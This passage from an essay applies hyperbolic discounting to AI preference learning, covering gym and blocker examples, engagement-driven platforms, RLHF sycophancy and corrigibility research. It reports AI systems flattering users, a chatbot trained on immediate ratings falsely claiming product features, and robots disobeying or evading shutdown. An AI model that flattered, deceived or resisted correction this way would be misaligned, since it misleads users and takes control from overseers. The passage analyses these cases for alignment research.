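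This neutrality leaves many comparisons open. In a second film example from Rabin and O'Donoghue, the person has a coupon for one of the four films. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 knows that if they still had the coupon on the third Saturday, they would use it then, because that week's film would be worth 8 to them and the next week's only 13/2. They would therefore use it on the second Saturday, because 5 is more than 8/2, and so they use it on the first, because 3 is more than 5/2, and see the worst film. If they could commit themselves on the first Saturday, they would choose the best film, which is worth 13/2 to them then, more than any of the others. Since the person chooses the worst film in one situation and the best in the other, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither film above the other.

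Bernheim and Rangel derive an exact rule for quasi-hyperbolic people who correctly foresee their own choices. Plan x is unambiguously better than plan y only if x has the higher value when x's rewards are multiplied by βδ for each step of delay, while y's rewards get the person's ordinary weight, βδ^t, after a delay of t steps. Suppose β is 0.95, δ is very close to 1 and each step is a day. A prize 30 days away must then be about 4.4 times as large as another prize on the same day for the criterion to rank it higher. The factor is this large because a series of temptations on the way to the larger prize could lead the person to settle for the smaller one. With a β of 0.99, the factor falls to about 1.3. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may be informative only over short periods, as in brief procrastination.

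They also suggest narrowing the evidence, for example by ignoring choices made in stages and counting only those in which a person commits to a whole plan at once. The best film then ranks above the worst, since a person can choose between those two only on the first Saturday. The third and fourth films remain unranked, because the person prefers the fourth in advance and the third when its day arrives. For ordinary problems of saving and spending, Bernheim and Rangel prove that this narrower criterion selects the plan the person prefers at the first moment. They see this as support for the long-run view in such problems, provided the first period is short.

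### Whether an earlier self may overrule a later one

Letting Sunday's plan overrule Thursday's wish means siding with a person's earlier self over their later one, and Read (2006), in *Which side are you on*, treats self-command as a matter of ethics. There is a good case against favouring the earlier self, which makes the plan but leaves the later self to do the work. An earlier preference is not obviously wiser, and a person planning days ahead may have a poor sense of what an evening will be like. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who suggests that giving in to the moment may produce some of the best experiences of a person's life, even ones they regret afterwards.

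However, the present self rarely bears all the consequences either. Someone who enjoys smoking at 30 may have the resulting disease at 60. If authority belongs to whoever bears the consequences, the 60-year-old also has a claim, but can't make it when the 30-year-old chooses to smoke. Rejecting the earlier self's authority therefore doesn't establish the present self's authority.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider several simple rules, including letting the present self decide, letting the earliest self decide and following the majority of selves. They find all of them arbitrary. For example, a majority of selves could be short-sighted, and it isn't clear that each should count equally. They conclude that economists first need an account of what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about this. Such an account may be necessary for conflicts between a person's preferences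 at 30 and at 60, but it helps little when someone's preferences about going to the gym conflict between Sunday and Thursday, because almost everyone would accept that they are the same person on both days.

### A smoker, a diner and a strict planner

Suppose each cigarette brings a smoker a pleasure of 10 now and a harm of 15 later, and his β is 0.5. The cigarette in front of him is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, while any future cigarette is worth (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5, so he sincerely wants to quit, but starting tomorrow. On the long-run view, every cigarette is worth −5 and he should stop now. A criterion that follows his first self would have him smoke today and quit tomorrow, which is uncomfortable because he can make the same plan every day. Yet the economists Gruber and Koszegi, in a model described by Rasmusen (2012), measure welfare by the first self's utility to argue for cigarette taxes.

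Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion doesn't rank smoking and quitting, but they would exclude choices people make while misperceiving their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road. They argue from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward. A choice made near those cues is then based on faulty information, and an analyst should rely on choices made elsewhere, such as advance commitments. This is a better reason to help the smoker quit than the fact that he made his plan earlier, and it doesn't require assuming an inner rational agent. It would apply to skipping the gym only if someone showed that people who skip exercise similarly misperceive their options.

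Suppose a woman signs up for a class on Thursday evenings and keeps skipping it to have dinner with friends. A hyperbolic model may predict her behaviour well, but that doesn't show she has a self-control problem. *Sophistication about Self-Control (2021)* identifies self-control problems by comparing people's ideal, predicted and actual choices, and people with self-control act as they ideally would. If the woman says before, during and after the dinner that this is how she wants to spend her evenings, she has no self-control problem by that test.

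Rabin and O'Donoghue describe the long-run perspective in two ways, which may favor different choices in her case. Giving every period equal weight may favor the class, while asking what she would wish if fully informed may favor the dinner. They claim only that their perspective is the natural one in most situations, and hers may be an exception. The extra weight on the present is part of what she values, so a system that removed it would be working against her. Another person might skip the same class, regret it every time and leave an identical record of actions. A learner can't tell these two people apart without evidence of what they endorse.

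An earlier self can also be too strict. In a third example from Rabin and O'Donoghue, a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. After subtracting the value of the televised sport the person would miss, the paper is worth 9 if written on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 5 on Sunday. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 foresees that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. Rabin and O'Donoghue call this "preemptive overcontrol". The long-run view favours Saturday, so by that standard a learner would be wrong to infer a preference for Friday from the person's choice.

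People may also overestimate their own weakness. Ek and Samahita (2019), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, gave people a tedious task with the option of surfing the internet, and asked what they would pay to have that option removed. They report excessive demand for this commitment. In a later online experiment, Ek and Samahita (2022) sold a commitment device that removed tempting videos only some of the time, so some buyers still faced the temptation they had paid to avoid. If such a buyer resists the videos, the purchase shows that they feared giving in, but it is poor evidence that their preferences conflict.

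A strict planner may instead misjudge the reward. Someone who rules out all evenings off before an exam may underestimate how much a friend's wedding will mean to them. If they go and remain glad they went, the later choice is the better evidence of what they value. The learner should then correct the earlier self's forecast, which changing the discount function would not do.

### Which discount function an assistant should use

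Ignoring the smoker's discounting looks reasonable, but a system acting for him still has to compare benefits and harms on different days, and weighting every day equally is only one way to do that. In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) describes Stuart Russell as drawn to an ethics in which the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences. Tasioulas links the appeal of this view to AI scientists' habit of treating optimisation as the core of rationality. Whether or not he is right, an assistant can't maximise the fulfilment of someone's preferences over time until its designers have chosen a weight for each date.

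Suppose an assistant can spend a person's voucher on a meal tonight, a concert in 3 days or a trip in 30 days. It knows that these are worth 10, 20 and 60 to the person when they happen, and that the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. The table shows the value of each option under five candidate sets of weights.

| Weights the assistant uses | Meal | Concert | Trip | Best option |
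|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's weights today | 10 | 5 | 1.9 | Meal |
| The person's weights a week ago | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Concert |
| The person's weights 30 days ago | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Trip |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 14.6 | 2.5 | Concert |
| Equal weights | 10 | 20 | 60 | Trip |

The reward function is correct in every row, and each of the three options is best in at least one. Deferring to "the earlier self" is also ambiguous, because the person would have chosen one option a week ago and another 30 days ago.

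If the assistant uses the person's current weights each day, it will reverse plans as the person does. It might reserve the trip a month in advance, then cancel it for a meal that night. Exponential weights would keep its plans stable, but a hyperbolic person's preferences don't determine the discount factor γ. A γ of 0.7 favours the meal, 0.9 the concert and 0.99 the trip.

In some cases the choice of weights makes no difference. If the trip were worth 400, it would be the better choice in all five rows, and the assistant could book it without deciding which self to follow. A cautious system could act alone only when every plausible discount function leads to the same choice, and otherwise leave the decision to the person. Mitrouchev and Buonomo attribute a related position to Sugden, who holds that economists should promote arrangements in which people can seek what they want, even if their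 preferences are incoherent.

That approach works less well when people ask a system to restrict their options. On Sunday, the smoker might tell the assistant not to order cigarettes on Thursday, whatever he says then. If he asks for them on Thursday, the assistant has to disobey one of his two instructions.

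## What AI systems do with the wrong preferences

An error in a learned reward function causes harm only when a system acts on it. Suppose a planning assistant that assumes exponential discounting watches an agent at the gym and infers that the benefit of exercise is at most 17.8, when it is actually 30. The agent then asks the assistant whether to buy a membership.

### Advice about the gym

The assistant plans with a γ of 0.9. If the benefit is 17.8, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 + 0.9(−16 + 0.9 × 17.8), or about −1. Any lower estimate of the benefit lowers that value, so the assistant advises against joining. With the true benefit of 30, the plan is worth 8.9 at the same γ and 13 with no discounting.

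A sophisticated agent would find nothing odd in this advice, since it was going home anyway. Because the agent doesn't join, the assistant never sees it exercise and has no reason to revise the estimate. The error becomes visible only if the assistant acts on its own. For example, an assistant that manages the agent's calendar will turn down the binding offer of a session 30 steps away, which the agent would have accepted.

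A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to wrong advice. The assistant recommends joining whenever it puts the benefit above 19.0, so an estimate of 20 still leads to the right advice at the current membership fee of 1. But that estimate makes the plan seem worth only 0.8. If the fee rose to 2, the assistant would tell the agent to give up a plan that is really worth 7.9.

The harm also depends on whether the learner gets the discount factor or the preferences wrong. A learner that kept the right benefit but inferred a γ of 0.5 would produce an assistant that is far too impatient and would give up a reward of 100 ten steps away for a reward of 1 today. A learner that explained the naive agent's behavior as a liking for buying memberships and a dislike of exercise would produce an assistant that might renew the membership every year and decline every session.

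### A website blocker

Commitment devices are hard to interpret for a learner that assumes exponential discounting. In its model, an extra option can't hurt an agent because the agent can ignore it, so no agent should pay to have an option removed.

Suppose visiting a video site gives someone pleasure worth 4 immediately and loses them work worth 7 one step later, and they discount with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). When the site is available, a visit is worth 4 − 7/2 = 0.5, so they visit. One step earlier, the same visit is worth 4/2 − 7/3, or about −0.33. A sophisticated person would therefore give up as much as 0.33 in advance for a program that blocks the site.

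A learner that is given the cost and assumes a γ of 0.9 will infer from the visits that the pleasure is at least 6.3. It must also account for the payment for the blocker, and if it has seen a hundred visits and one purchase, the easiest explanation is that the payment was a random error. An assistant that treated the payment as an error would help the person get around the blocker when asked. If it had estimated the pleasure at 7, it would value each visit at 0.7, but the true value at the same discount rate is −2.3.

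The learner could instead infer that the person dislikes the site. In the standard model, dislike doesn't fully explain paying for a blocker, because someone who disliked the site could stay away without one. The explanation works better if the learner assumes that people foresee their own random mistakes. With softmax noise at α = 1, someone who would lose 1 by visiting the site and nothing by working will visit by mistake about 27 per cent of the time, so blocking it is worth 0.27 to them. At that noise level, no amount of dislike makes the blocker worth more than about 0.28 for a single choice, so dislike would not explain a larger payment. An assistant that concluded that the person dislikes the site might also hide it at weekends, when the person has no work to miss and enjoys watching.

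An assistant with a hyperbolic model would at least recognise the blocker as a deliberate restriction. It would still need to find out why the person wants to lift it, since they may need a video for work. If they are tempted, the assistant must decide whether to follow the preference they had when they set up the blocker or the one they have now.

### When longer sessions mean less welfare

The gym assistant and the blocker are worked examples with invented numbers, but recommendation systems already infer what people want from their behaviour on a very large scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone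 would take the bowl away.

As in Peysakhovich's model, the user has an impulsive system 1 and a planning system 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The user sees a stream of items. Four numbers describe what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- **W** is what system 2 gives up by spending the time on another item.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
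- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, system 2 has had enough but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. So for a user who visits the platform,

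Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p increases the first quantity and decreases the second. System 2 anticipates this, so the user never opens the site if the expected welfare is negative. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Average session length | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
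| More interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Session length rises from 10 items to 14 in both the second and third rows, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which change it has made. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly leaves for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero welfare.

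Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. Suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1, because people often enjoy moreish content. With q at 0.9, the user is best off when p is 0.5, with sessions of 11 items and a welfare of 6. Welfare rises with session length up to that point and then falls, and the longest sessions, of about 19 items, again leave the user with a welfare of 0.

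Good intentions don't solve the problem, since the model already assumes a well-intentioned platform. Kleinberg and colleagues add that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked content based on the user's activity would have the same problem. An assistant that learned from browsing records would too.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open why people might carry on when they would rather have stopped, so their model isn't specific to hyperbolic discounting. Present bias is one reason. The inference still fails in the same way as at the gym, because the platform uses a model in which people's choices always match their preferences.

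Kleinberg and colleagues cite field experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022), in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. These people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. The results cast doubt on the idea that heavy use shows high welfare, but they fit the model less well than they seem to. The model's users visit only when they expect to gain, and their expectations are correct on average, so keeping them away should make them worse off or, at the extreme, no different. People who become happier when they stop look more like naive users who misjudge how long they will stay. In the table's example, with p at 0.9, a naive user who planned to leave on time would expect a welfare of 5 per visit but get −4, and might keep visiting.

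Neither result tests the model's main claim that a change in content can lengthen sessions and lower welfare. Testing it would require measuring welfare independently while a platform varied what it showed.

### Ratings given before the consequences

To learn what people want, developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than IRL. People rate answers or say which of two they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. The reward model treats a rating as a measure of how good the answer was, and it contains no discount function or theory of how people plan.

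This is reasonable if the person can judge the whole value of the answer on the spot, as with a joke. It can go wrong when the answer affects what happens later, because the rating then also depends on what the person expects to happen and how much weight they give it today.

Suppose someone shows a language model a weak business plan. A flattering answer gives them 5 units of pleasure now and leads to a loss of 8 units in nine days. A candid answer causes them 1 unit of discomfort now and leads to a gain of 6 units in nine days. The table compares two people who might rate these answers.

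| | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total value without discounting | −3 | 5 |
| Rating by someone who foresees everything but discounts hyperbolically (k = 1 per day) | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Rating by someone who doesn't discount but believes the flattery, and so expects a gain of 6 from both | 11 | 5 |

Both people prefer the flattering answer, so a reward model trained on their ratings would learn the same thing from each. Telling them the outcome before they rate would change the second person's mind but not the first's, because the first already knew. Waiting nine days and asking again should help with both, because by then the pleasure is over and the loss has arrived.

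In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released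 the update because of the positive signals from users.

So a real system became worse by its developer's own standards while users' immediate reactions were favourable. The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account mentions discounting or reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Users' approval of the flattery would be a case of discounting only if they cared too little about its later effects. Some may not have known that there would be any, and others may have enjoyed flattery that did them no later harm.

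### Rating with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when ratings come after the outcome. Their chatbots advised customers choosing between products, restaurants or courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see what each product offered and the customer couldn't. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1, and one whose purchase had it scored up to 1, depending on the price.

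When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as telling a customer that a television had the 8K resolution they needed. In the alternative method, a language model simulated the purchase and its result before the rating was given. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together.

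A language model also played the customer and gave the ratings during training. But Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
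| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the kind of measurement OpenAI had from its user trial. This measurement barely differs between a chatbot that misleads people and one that doesn't.

The customers were unhappy because they had believed something false, not because they discounted the future. They learned the truth in the same session, with no real wait. Liang and colleagues define a customer's utility with an exponential discount function, so their model can't represent someone who knows the consequences and reverses a plan anyway. Their simulated outcomes would correct the person who believed the flattery about the business plan. The experiment doesn't address whether such simulations would change the ratings of someone who is strongly present-biased.

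### Assistants for long-run goals

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that the problem goes well beyond false claims. Ratings reflect immediate relief, speed and reassurance, but not the gradual loss of a skill or a friendship. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which productivity rose early on while expertise slowly eroded. Their paper reviews other people's research and proposes a change of direction, so it does not measure how much of this harm comes from training on ratings. They say such training isn't the only cause.

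*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a test for assistants with 250 scenarios, each of which gives a user a long-term goal and a conflicting immediate preference. GPT‑4o wrote the detailed scenarios, and the instructions described the goal as the user's genuine objective. A test like this can show whether an assistant supports the stated goal, but not whether it would recognise a person whose immediate preference should take priority, like the woman who is glad to miss her class for dinner with friends.

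*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person still endorses it at some later time T, a criterion that depends less on the designer's opinion. This is the reverse of deferring to the earliest self, but the result can depend on the choice of T. A smoker may endorse his habit at 40 but not at 60. On its own, the criterion could also reward an assistant for talking the person into liking what had happened.

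Language models may bring their own time preferences to this work. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured these preferences in small models, using a standard questionnaire about choosing between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The models' answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate, k, below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, a payment 30 days away keeps about 72 per cent of its value for a person and at least 87 per cent for the models.

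This patience was not stable. Asking the models to reason step by step made one more present-biased and a larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered their main model a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment could meet. The model chose the later payment about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading commercial models got 95 to 100 per cent of these questions right, so the result may not apply to the systems most people use.

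A model's patience is also different from its beliefs about a user's patience. An assistant could make patient choices in every question about money and still misread why a user skips the gym. The findings matter more directly when language models simulate people, as in the training experiments of Liang and colleagues. If the simulated customers discount erratically or less steeply than real ones, their ratings will not reproduce the mistakes that present bias would cause in human ratings.

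### Why a confident learner resists correction

People can limit the damage from all these errors if they can overrule the system. Several papers from 2016 and 2017 examined whether a system that learns preferences would let them.

The hopeful argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. A robot that allows for error in its estimate of a person's preferences has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's decision to do so is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

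The gym example shows how this depends on the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose an assistant can keep or cancel an exercise session for someone who already has a membership. It considers two possible values for the benefit of exercise, 16.7 and 30. With a γ of 0.9, the session is worth about −1 in the first case and 11 in the second. The person tells the assistant to keep the session. If the assistant models this instruction as a noisy choice with α = 1, the probability of receiving it is 27 per cent when the benefit is 16.7 and almost 100 per cent when the benefit is 30.

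| Probability of the true benefit, 30, before the instruction | After the instruction | Expected value of keeping the session | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 1.0 | Keeps it |
| 1% | 4% | −0.6 | Cancels it anyway |

If the person had said nothing, the assistant would have cancelled the session in both cases. The instruction changes its decision at 5 per cent, but at 1 per cent the assistant concludes that the person has probably made a mistake. An exponential learner can easily become that confident for bad reasons, as the learner with a fixed noise level did in the nine-day task.

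Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot must sometimes disobey a person to be more useful to them than a robot that always obeys. In their model, the person gives an order at each step, and the robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and decides whether to comply. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best robot gets better results for the person than an always-obedient one. As it learns more, it comes to obey only the correct orders.

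The result reverses when the robot's model is wrong in certain ways. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that did not know about some features people cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did well. A wrong assumption about the amount of noise in people's orders made no difference to robots that inferred the preferences under which those orders were most likely.

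Milli and colleagues did not test a wrong discount function, and most of their analysis couldn't have revealed its effects because it treats each step as independent of the next, so no order has delayed consequences. An exponential learner may resemble the robot with missing features, since it cannot represent the reason for some of the orders it receives. By that analogy, it would dismiss a request to keep a binding booking as an error. This is plausible, but none of these papers demonstrates it.

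They also suggested a safeguard. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether its own model would have led it to follow people's first orders. If the model often would not have, the robot assumes that the model is wrong and goes on obeying. This should catch some errors, but it would probably miss the error about the sophisticated agent at the gym, because an exponential model with the wrong benefit fits that agent's behaviour perfectly.

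Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the objection more forcefully with the example of a robot that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The error reverses a sign, so the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It takes that action whatever people tell it to do, even to shut down. Overall, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 and more than the person can gain in all the other cases combined.

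If the robot is built to shut down on command regardless of its beliefs, the person can again expect to gain, by 0.9 on average. But Carey shows that this protection fails too if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which people can give the command. He explains that the earlier theorems do not apply because they assume that the robot correctly calculates its beliefs about people's preferences.

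Carey says that faulty discount rates can cause related problems, but he doesn't work out an example. In the worst case, a wrong discount rate can be as serious a mistake as a reversed sign, since Skalse and Abate's theorems include pairs of people who behave identically but whose preferences are exact opposites at a slightly different γ. For people with ordinary rewards, the danger is probably closer to the cancelled gym session than to a loss of 50.

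Later work treats deference as something to build in separately. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had already noted another weakness: a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, get it there and then decide for itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, an agent that maximises the discounted total of a single reward function cannot meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction. It proposes giving the agent several objectives in a strict order, so that it considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety objectives.

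If the gym assistant put obeying calendar instructions above everything else, it would keep the session when told to, no matter how sure it was that exercise was worth only 16.7. It would still advise the next similar person not to join.
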